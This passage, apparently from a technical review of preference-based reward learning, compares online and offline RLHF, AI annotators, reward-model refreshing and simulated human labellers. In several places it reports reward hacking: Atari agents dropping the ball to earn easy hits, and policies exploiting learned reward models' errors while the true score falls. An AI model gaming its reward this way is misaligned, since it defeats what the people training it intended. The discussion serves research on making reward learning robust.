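Live labelling was also hard to run. It linked data collection, reward fitting and RL so closely that a bug in one could ruin the whole experiment, and the researchers often had to switch to offline training to find the bug. The labelling company's quality checks were so slow that by the time they identified a careless annotator, some of that person's labels had already gone into the reward model. The researchers also failed to notice in time that annotators were rewarding copying. The resulting model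 copied whole sentences 98% of the time when it summarized news.

Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting labels in batches instead. The developers label a batch of responses from the starting model, fit a reward model, freeze it and train the policy. They then label a batch from the new policy and repeat. The reward model can become outdated within a round, but the developers have time to check the labels before training on them and can test each part of the system separately.

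Later developers worked in much the same way. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described updating an assistant's preference model and policy roughly weekly with fresh human feedback. Meta also collected feedback in weekly batches for Llama 2 in 2023, and used comparisons of recent chat models to train the next versions.

These projects show that repeated labelling is practical on a large scale and that successive models can keep improving. They can't show how much of the improvement came from labelling new behaviour, because each round also adds more data, and annotators and developers gain experience. To measure that, developers would need a parallel series with the same number of new labels on the original model's responses.

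### Why fresh responses help

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested the effect of fresh responses without adding labels to the reward model's training data. They trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons, treated its judgements as the ground truth, and used it to relabel the original comparisons. The offline method trained a policy directly on the relabelled comparisons. The online method trained a smaller preference model on them, which then stayed fixed and labelled pairs of responses from the current policy. Both methods used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards a set target.

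The test covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The online method reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Its lead was larger for summaries and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline method but kept one setting for the online method, so tuning did not cause the online method's lead. With either method, the win rate eventually fell as the policy moved further from the starting model.

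The online method may do better because it trains on a wider range of responses. To test this, the researchers saved every pair from an online run and used them as a fixed dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, as expected. In random order, the same pairs were little better than the ordinary offline data on most of the datasets, although slight shuffling did no harm. The wider range of responses is therefore only part of the explanation. The policy also seems to learn more from responses it is likely to produce at that point in training.

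There were exceptions. On the Chatbot Arena conversations, shuffled data came much closer to online training. It also matched online training when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a simpler loss that only imitates the winning response.

Better responses did not close the gap between online and offline training either. When both responses in each pair came from the final online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the starting model. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better, even though the responses were of lower quality. Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly.

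Used as classifiers, offline policies picked the preferred response in the dataset 60% to 70% of the time, while online policies did so less than 50% of the time. But the offline policies wrote worse responses. The loss only requires the preferred response to become more likely relative to the rejected one, so both can become less likely. Suppose the preferred response's probability falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected response's from 10% to 1%. The preferred response is now five times as likely as the rejected one, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that nobody compared. Tang and colleagues found that preferred responses did become less likely, most of all in offline training.

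The study does not determine how much new labels would add. The fixed preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data, which probably explains part of the eventual decline.

### How often to sample, and when it backfires

Training can work well even when the samples come from a somewhat outdated copy of the policy. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) tested semi-online DPO, in which the model copy that writes the responses updates only periodically. The tasks included problems with checkable answers and open-ended requests. Fixed scorers rated the responses. Fully online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares each response's score with the average for its prompt. Both did much better than offline DPO, and semi-online DPO came close to them. This agrees with the finding that slightly shuffled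 data works nearly as well as perfectly ordered data, and it supports working in batches.

Fresh responses can also reduce the amount of data needed. *LIONs* (2024) took a model already trained on 10,000 offline pairs and added one round of online DPO with 10,000 samples and a fixed reward model. The result was comparable to offline DPO on 100,000 pairs, five times as much data in total. The comparison used automatic scores, and the paper notes that another reward model might give different results.

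*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) also found that an online method beat offline DPO and IPO. The same preference model labelled the data for all three methods and judged one of the two tests, so a high score on that test could partly reflect the model's mistakes. GPT-4 judged the other test.

*CroCo* (2026) reports the opposite result. It compared offline and online DPO using the same external reward model, sampling 16 responses per prompt in the online version. Offline DPO rose to about 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline throughout and was much less stable. *CroCo* attributes this to online training repeatedly rewarding whatever the reward model overrates, whereas offline training uses the reward model only once, to label a fixed set of responses.

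This explanation is consistent with the other results, but a comparison with one reward model can't confirm it. The offline data in *CroCo* came from the model's own responses, so it was close to the starting policy, a property that helped offline training in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Fresh responses are useful only while the scorer is accurate on them. If it makes large errors on new text, sampling more of that text gives the policy more chances to exploit those errors.

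### Language models as annotators

A language model can also label new responses. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noted in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* that preference datasets are usually collected before training and often contain another model's responses. At each training step in their method, the current policy writes two responses, a separate language model picks the better one, and the policy trains on that choice with DPO or a similar loss. In human evaluations on several tasks, the method beat both offline training and ordinary RLHF.

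Every label in this method is new, but the annotator never changes and there is no separate reward model to refit. An annotator with broad knowledge may handle unfamiliar text better than a small reward model fitted to old comparisons. Similarly, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found that having a language model score responses directly during RL worked better than first training a reward model on its preferences. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, replaced binary choices with scores and reported better agreement with people and better results than either online AI preferences or online RLHF.

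However, a strong annotator can make a training method look good. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) examines pipelines that first fine-tune a model on example responses and then apply RL with AI feedback. It attributes virtually all the improvement from the RL step to using a stronger model as the critic, such as GPT-4, than as the writer of the examples, such as GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses worked better than the full pipelines. A fair comparison of online and offline feedback therefore needs the same annotator for both, as in the experiment by Tang and colleagues, where one ground-truth model supplied the labels behind both methods.

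### Refreshing the reward model

Few language-model experiments update the reward model with new labels while the policy trains. Jia (2026) did so in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, using GPT-4 as the annotator. The experiment added 32 labelled pairs in each of 300 rounds, for a total of 9,600. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics.

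| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 65.9 |
| Online DPO | 50.8 | 67.2 |
| Offline PPO | 49.2 | 67.2 |
| Online PPO, reward model refitted each round | 49.9 | 67.6 |
| Jia's method, PbPO | 57.6 | 72.4 |

With ordinary PPO, refitting the reward model made a difference of only 0.7 points for one model and 0.4 for the other, which is similar to the variation between runs on individual tests. The offline dataset also included responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters, so it may have contained better answers than the 7-billion-parameter policies could write. The tests measure correctness, which may not improve much when a model learns to write responses that an annotator prefers.

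PbPO also refits its reward model every round, but it chooses its comparisons and rewards more carefully. It trains a second policy whose responses differ from those of the previous round's policy in ways that earlier labels don't cover, and compares the two policies' responses. Among the reward functions that fit the labels well, it uses the one that gives the new policy the smallest advantage over the previous one. Performance fell when Jia removed either part, and it fell much more without the cautious reward. This suggests that how a method uses new labels can matter more than whether it collects them.

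*D2PO* (2024) uses new preferences to update a scoring model, which then labels many more responses for DPO. The method improved performance with fewer human-labelled preferences than the alternatives. The scoring model makes each new label more useful, which is close to the original purpose of the 2017 loop.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studied what the new labels should contain. Strong Claude Opus models stood in for a human expert. The weaker models being trained were Qwen3-8B, which wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which planned alignment research experiments. The expert judged each response on its own, with a written critique and a score, so this isn't strictly learning from preferences. The cycle is otherwise the same as in batched online RLHF. A copy of the weaker model learned to grade like the expert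 and supplied the reward for RL, and the expert regularly graded new responses to update that copy.

Ye and Benton first trained the policies directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 graded samples and raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows the share of that gain recovered by each method that used fewer graded samples.

| Task | How the reward model learned | Expert samples at start | Added each round | Gain recovered |
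|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Grading prompt only, no updates | None | None | 8% |
| Stories | Full critiques | 3,000 | 1,500 every 500 steps | About 80% |
| Stories | Full critiques | 9,000 | 4,500 every 500 steps | About 80% |
| Stories | Full critiques | 20,000 | 10,000 every 800 steps | 100% |
| Plans | Grading prompt only, no updates | None | None | 39% |
| Plans | Full critiques | 3,000 | 1,500 every 250 steps | 100% |
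| Plans | Full critiques | 6,000 | 3,000 every 250 steps | 100% |

The critiques made a large difference. In the story task, Ye and Benton trained another reward model on the scores alone, with as much data as the largest run in the table. Each update brought it back into agreement with the expert, but in every round the policy over-optimized it within 200 steps, so that the learned reward kept rising while the expert's score fell. A reward model trained only on the critiques did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores with the same amount of data. Unlike a score, a critique gives reasons why a story is weak, and these may still apply when the policy starts writing different stories.

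A simple approximation shows why a refreshed reward model can go wrong again so soon. For a small training step of size $\eta$, the change in the expert's average score is roughly

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}(x,y)\, A_{\text{proxy}}(x,y)\big]$$

where $A_{\text{proxy}}$ is the learned reward for a response minus the average for that prompt. If the expert and the reward model tend to favour the same responses, the step should help. But the average is over the current policy's responses, and every step changes them. Ye and Benton found that the agreement fell during training, and that the expert's score sometimes dropped even while the correlation was still positive. Measuring the correlation reliably took around 1,000 expert samples, so frequent checks would use up much of the labelling budget.

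Changing only the reward model's instructions took fewer resources but was less effective. In the story task, rubrics based on the expert's critiques recovered up to 35% of the gain using about 3,000 expert samples, and later updates added little. In the planning task, rubrics did no better than the original grading prompt. When the researchers updated the instructions, choosing responses for feedback by uncertainty or disagreement did no better than random selection.

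These results come from one or two runs per method. The main comparisons also don't include a reward model trained on the same number of critiques, all provided at the start. The results therefore show that a regularly updated reward model can work well, but not how much of the benefit comes from the timing of the updates.

Like Wolf and colleagues before them, Ye and Benton found that over-optimization was hard to undo. Adding labels after a bad round may repair the reward model but leave the policy stuck. Developers can instead restart the policy from the original model, or label new responses before the policy has gone far in exploiting the reward model.

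*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* retrains the reward model on the current policy's samples without new labels, which is only a partial correction. This training can adapt the reward model to the new text, but the samples contain no human judgements of it. If the policy has found a style that people dislike and the reward model overrates, correcting the reward model still requires human feedback on that style.

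### The case for fixed data

A fixed dataset is cheaper and often already exists. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists public collections that include 385,000 human preferences across 18 subject areas and about a million AI-generated preferences. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) trains a model to reply to online customer reviews. It uses past reviews and replies because collecting user feedback during training would cost too much. Since many past replies are mediocre, the method also relaxes the usual constraint that keeps a policy close to its data.

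Fixed data also makes experiments easier to repeat. Two research groups can train on the same dataset and attribute a difference in results to their methods. In online training, a small difference between two policies leads to different responses and labels, so the datasets diverge. Developers can also inspect a fixed dataset for harmful text and careless labels before training on it. Using fixed data matters most when the feedback comes from the public, because live collection would expose customers to a half-trained model's mistakes.

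Offline training is also simpler. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports results comparable to PPO without careful tuning or a complex distributed system. The paper acknowledges that its method does not address responses unlike those in the dataset.

Better offline methods might narrow the gap. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, point out that most evidence for online training comes from comparisons with DPO and closely related methods, which have their own weaknesses. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if the starting model is ideal on some prompts and poor on others, DPO and IPO can't improve the poor responses without moving the model away from the ideal ones. Their alternative, EXPO, avoids this. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, EXPO won 20.3% of comparisons after a correction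 for response length, against 16.7% for DPO and 13.3% for IPO. Without the correction, EXPO and DPO both won 14.6%. The test included no online method, so it doesn't show whether a better loss would be enough to match online training.

Developers who can afford only one round of labelling can still choose which responses to label. Experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest including the starting model's own responses, even if a stronger model could write better ones. If developers can afford a second round, they can label the trained model's responses and fit the reward again. Tang and colleagues say that an offline method that keeps updating its dataset is effectively online.

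## Real and simulated human labels

In most experiments that compare online RLHF with other methods, a program labels the data. It looks up the ground-truth reward of two clips or episodes and picks the one with the higher reward, sometimes with random errors added. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues labelled their whole benchmark this way because collecting so many preferences from human experts would have cost too much. Even at four seconds per label, a typical speed for the short clips used in 2017, one round of 6,241 labels in the pandemic task would take a person about seven hours.

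Synthetic labels follow the same reward function that the experimenter later uses to score the policy. A person may have a different goal in mind, or may judge a clip by something other than its total reward.

### Contractors against a program

Christiano and colleagues trained the same kinds of agent on human and synthetic labels. In the robotics tasks, training on 700 human labels per task nearly matched training on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as useful as synthetic labels to equally useful, depending on the task. Contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm supplied most of the labels, but an author labelled two tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, to save time.

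On the Ant task, human labels did significantly better than synthetic ones. Contractors had instructions to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and to compare speeds only if that didn't decide the choice. Standing upright seems to have been a useful intermediate goal for the robot. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less.

On most Atari games, 5,500 human labels did as well as or slightly worse than the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as 40% fewer (3,300). Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels sometimes did worse because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with others labelling the same run, and worked at uneven rates. If many labels arrive in one burst, they cover only the narrow range of behaviour the agent shows at that time. On the Hopper task, progress was irregular because one contractor departed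 from the usual schedule.

Qbert and Enduro were exceptions, in opposite directions. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it learned little from synthetic labels. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and the resulting agent beat the same RL algorithm trained on the true score. This advantage probably depended on that algorithm exploring badly. With a different algorithm, Ibarz and colleagues scored about 1,600 in Enduro using 6,800 synthetic labels and no demonstrations, while the 2017 agent scored 0 with 5,500 synthetic labels.

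Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the results with synthetic labels are averaged over five runs in robotics and three on Atari. Small gaps between the two are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

The instructions also left contractors little room for goals of their own. For Hopper, the robot that moved further to the right won, and height broke ties. For Reacher, a robot arm that should touch a target, contractors were told to prefer a clip that stayed at an intermediate distance over one that was near the target half the time and far away the other half. A penalty on the square of the distance would rank the two clips the same way. These experiments mainly tested whether people can apply a written reward function quickly and consistently.

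Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviours for which they had no reward function, giving the labels themselves and judging the results from videos. The Hopper robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 queries, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 queries, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. A person with a clear goal can therefore teach a backflip this way, but there is no score for comparing the result with another method's.

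### When people reward something else

Ibarz and colleagues found synthetic labels more effective than human ones overall. The two kinds of label did about equally well in most of the nine games they tested. Human labels were better only in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Part of the reason was that the annotators rewarded things the games don't. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Under the resulting reward function, the agent could get more reward by missing the ball and then making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. Annotators also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the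 same fruitless behaviour instead of exploring further.

These failures involve two different problems. An agent that drops the ball so it can hit it again is hacking the learned reward, and the annotator would presumably object. A cautious agent in Montezuma's Revenge may be closer to what the annotator wanted, but it still loses points under the game's scoring. This second problem can't arise with synthetic labels, because the labeller's goal is identical to the score.

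Annotators also mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors at these rates to synthetic labels, performance hardly fell in most games but fell substantially in Montezuma's Revenge. Human labels also arrived later. People labelled new clips about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps, while the program labelled them every 100,000 steps. This delay may explain some of the gap, since online training relies on new labels to correct exploits.

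### Simulated teachers with human faults

Human labels are slow to collect, so Lee and colleagues used simulated teachers with human faults in their *B-Pref* benchmark. Each teacher has one fault and is otherwise perfect. They tested PEBBLE and a PPO version of the 2017 method on two locomotion and two manipulation tasks, with ten runs each.

| Teacher | How it answers | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
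| Oracle | Always prefers the segment with more reward | Fairly efficient |
| Stoc | Chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities | Often poor |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | Often poor |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both segments earn too little | Fairly efficient; better than Oracle on Quadruped |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals are close | Fairly efficient; better than Oracle on Quadruped |
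| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a segment | Not singled out in the analysis |

The Myopic teacher multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it, so the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the weight. The thresholds for Skip and Equal are a tenth of the current policy's average total reward over a segment of that length, so they rise as the agent improves.

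The results for Skip and Equal show that perfect labels aren't always the most useful ones. The Oracle gives the same label whether one segment is slightly better or far better, and the loss pushes the two rewards apart in both cases. A tie indicates that the gap is small. Ibarz and colleagues describe the same limitation, in which a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100.

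Wrong answers did the most damage. An error rate of 10%, the top of the range that Ibarz and colleagues measured in people, hurt more here than in most Atari games. The usual allowance for human error, treating 10% of answers as random, probably doesn't explain the difference. Lee and colleagues also made this allowance on the Walker task and gained very little from it.

All six teachers base their labels on the total reward in each segment, though some weight it unevenly or answer wrongly. People may judge segments in some other way.

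### Judging decisions instead of totals

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the total reward within a segment its partial return. They propose that people judge a segment by its regret instead, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

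$V^*(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent acts optimally from then on. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if it takes action $a$ first and acts optimally afterwards. Regret is zero for a segment of optimal actions and positive for any other. If chance plays no part and there is no discounting, the sum simplifies to

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(r(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

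where $r(\sigma)$ is the partial return. Regret therefore takes into account where the segment leaves the agent as well as what it earned on the way.

The two models can disagree, as in this small case, which takes its rewards from an example in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026). A vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. It starts five moves from the goal, so the best possible return is 45. In one segment it drives three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin. In the other it drives three moves towards the goal.

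| | Away, with coin | Towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | -2 | -3 |
| Best return still available afterwards | 42 | 48 |
| Sum of the two | 40 | 45 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a 73% chance that people prefer the trip away from the goal if they judge by partial return, and a 0.7% chance if they judge by regret. Most people would probably choose the vehicle heading for the goal. Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example, in which one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second car has lost any reward, so a labeller who added up rewards would prefer the first.

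Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a gridworld and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did. Reward functions learned with the regret model also tended to produce better policies. But the task was deterministic, so the data can't separate regret from a third model, change in expected return, which also includes luck. Buying a lottery ticket that wins scores well under that model but badly under regret, because the purchase was a bad decision. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less likely in an unfamiliar field. Researchers also disagree about which kind of regret to use. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite two 2026 papers arguing that regret measured against the policy that produced the behaviour can match human judgement better.

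Preferences based on regret can also be more informative than those based on partial return. Suppose an agent chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 0 or $x$ with equal chance. Error-free labels based on partial return show only that $x$ beats 1 and 1 beats 0. These labels are the same for $x=1.5$, when the certain reward is better on average, and for $x=3$, when the gamble is better. Labels based on regret compare the decisions, so they differ in the two cases. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based preferences identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, while preferences based on partial return can fail to.

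If people do judge by regret, the loss function in online RLHF is based on the wrong model of their preferences. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences. The advantage of an action, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, is its regret with the sign reversed. A program that fits regret-based labels as if they reflected summed rewards will therefore learn the advantage and treat it as a reward. This can do surprisingly little harm. The advantage is zero for the best action in every state and negative for all others, so a policy that maximizes it acts optimally.

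The fitted reward function can go wrong when episodes vary in length, because adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length. If the function adds 3 per step in the vehicle example, driving back and forth earns a positive reward for as long as the episode lasts, and reaching the goal ends the episode. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes for another reason, which also avoided this problem.

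### Why PBRR labels whole trajectories

Realistic synthetic labels for short clips require computing regret, which depends on the optimal values $V^*$ and $Q^*$. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation for tasks with continuous states and actions. They compare whole trajectories instead, because the models then produce largely the same labels. If two trajectories start in the same state, $V^*(s_{\text{start}})$ cancels in the comparison. No reward can be earned after an episode ends, so $V^*(s_{\text{end}})$ is zero. In a deterministic task, the difference in regret is then the difference in return. If the vehicle in the example drives optimally after each segment, the complete trips earn 40 and 45, and the gap of 5 equals the gap in regret.

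The argument is weaker for some benchmark tasks. Where chance affects the outcome, the total also reflects luck, so the labels follow change in expected return instead of regret. In the glucose task, the researchers cut each episode into thirds to save memory, so the first third usually stops before the episode is over, and the other two start from states that differ between episodes. The researchers also acknowledge that it is unclear whether people would judge whole trajectories by regret.

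Discounting also makes the labels less realistic. The labelling program multiplies rewards by 0.99 for each step that has passed. If the discount restarts with each third of a glucose episode, half the weight falls on the first 69 of 1,920 steps, or less than six hours out of nearly seven days. A person comparing two week-long clips of treatment would be unlikely to weigh them this way. This bias towards the start of a clip is the opposite of the Myopic teacher's, which favours the end.

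Labeling whole trajectories also makes it harder to assign credit, since a single label in the traffic task covers 300 steps instead of the 25 in an Atari clip. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect this explains some of the noise in their results. They still use whole trajectories because they want to test whether a method can repair a faulty reward, without also testing whether it can cope with unrealistic labels.

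This choice also affects the Online-RLHF baseline, possibly more than it affects PBRR. PBRR's proxy already gives each step a reward, and many of these rewards are right, while the baseline must learn every step's reward from labels on long episodes. Real annotators could label short clips for the baseline, using whatever standard people actually use, and this might reduce PBRR's lead.

### PBRR with noisier labels

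Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested PBRR with less reliable labels, by adding a temperature $T$ to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(\tau_1)-r(\tau_2)}{T}\right)$$

The other experiments use $T=1$. Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every difference in return. When two returns differ by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ points, the labeller labels the pair correctly 90% of the time at $T=1$, 88% at $T=1.1$ and 75% at $T=2$. In the gridworld, PBRR performed as well at $T=1.1$ as at $T=1$, but this was a very small change in temperature. Its performance degraded at $T=2$.

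The researchers ran this test only on PBRR and only in the gridworld, so it doesn't show whether the same noise would affect the Online-RLHF baseline more or less. The effect of temperature also depends on the scale of the rewards. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the returns of different policies can be thousands of points apart. Unless the researchers rescaled the rewards, doubling the temperature would leave nearly all labels correct on pairs with gaps that large.

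People also make other kinds of error. With a gap of 10 points, the chance of a wrong label is only 0.7% even at $T=2$, but a person can press the wrong key however large the gap is. Such errors could be especially harmful to PBRR, because its loss uses the label to determine which reward to change. If the proxy ranks a pair correctly but the label is wrong, the loss counts the pair as one of the proxy's mistakes and lowers the reward of the better trajectory. This can leave good behaviour underrated, which is the kind of error that PBRR has most trouble finding later.

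Human errors would also be correlated. In a round of the traffic task, each of the 38 trajectories appears in 19 comparisons. The program adds noise to each label separately, so if a few of the 19 labels are wrong, the others can outweigh them. But a person who misunderstands a trajectory may get all 19 wrong in the same way.

### What a human comparison would have to measure

Cao and colleagues have already run a small human test of reward repair, comparing RRM with PEBBLE on a window-opening task. Their volunteers could see each clip's cumulative reward, which probably influenced them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this kind of influence directly by showing people the partial return or the regret of each segment, and found that people's choices closely followed whichever quantity they saw.

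Training people to apply one of the two models also worked well. But when trained people were asked to apply a model in a new domain, their choices no longer followed one of the two, perhaps because the task was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some models and settings but not others. The 2017 instructions, which told contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip, may therefore have pushed them towards partial return, the model the algorithm assumes.

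A study comparing the Online-RLHF baseline with PBRR would need to give participants the same instructions for both methods and show them no computed scores. It should also measure hours of human work instead of the number of labels. PBRR's 361 traffic labels require a person to watch 38 episodes, while the baseline's 361 pairs come from a pool of more than 200, so a person might have to watch several times as many. The hours for PBRR should include the time someone spends writing the proxy. Ideally, participants would write their own proxies, since researchers chose the benchmark's proxies to demonstrate reward hacking.

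The researchers would also have to measure how often people label each method's pairs wrongly, for example by repeating some pairs and giving others to several people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that errors on PBRR's pairs should be rare, because a policy that hacks the proxy looks very different from a safe reference policy. This is plausible when one policy blocks an on-ramp, but less so in later rounds, when both policies are fairly good. The baseline selects the pairs on which its reward models disagree most, and these may also be harder for people to label.

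In a simulator, researchers can evaluate the trained policies with the ground-truth reward, but it may penalize a policy for doing what the annotators wanted, as in Montezuma's Revenge. A second group of people could instead compare the final policies without knowing which method produced them. Each method would also need several complete runs with different annotators, because a single run per task, as in the 2017 experiments, can't separate the method's effect from the annotators' effect.
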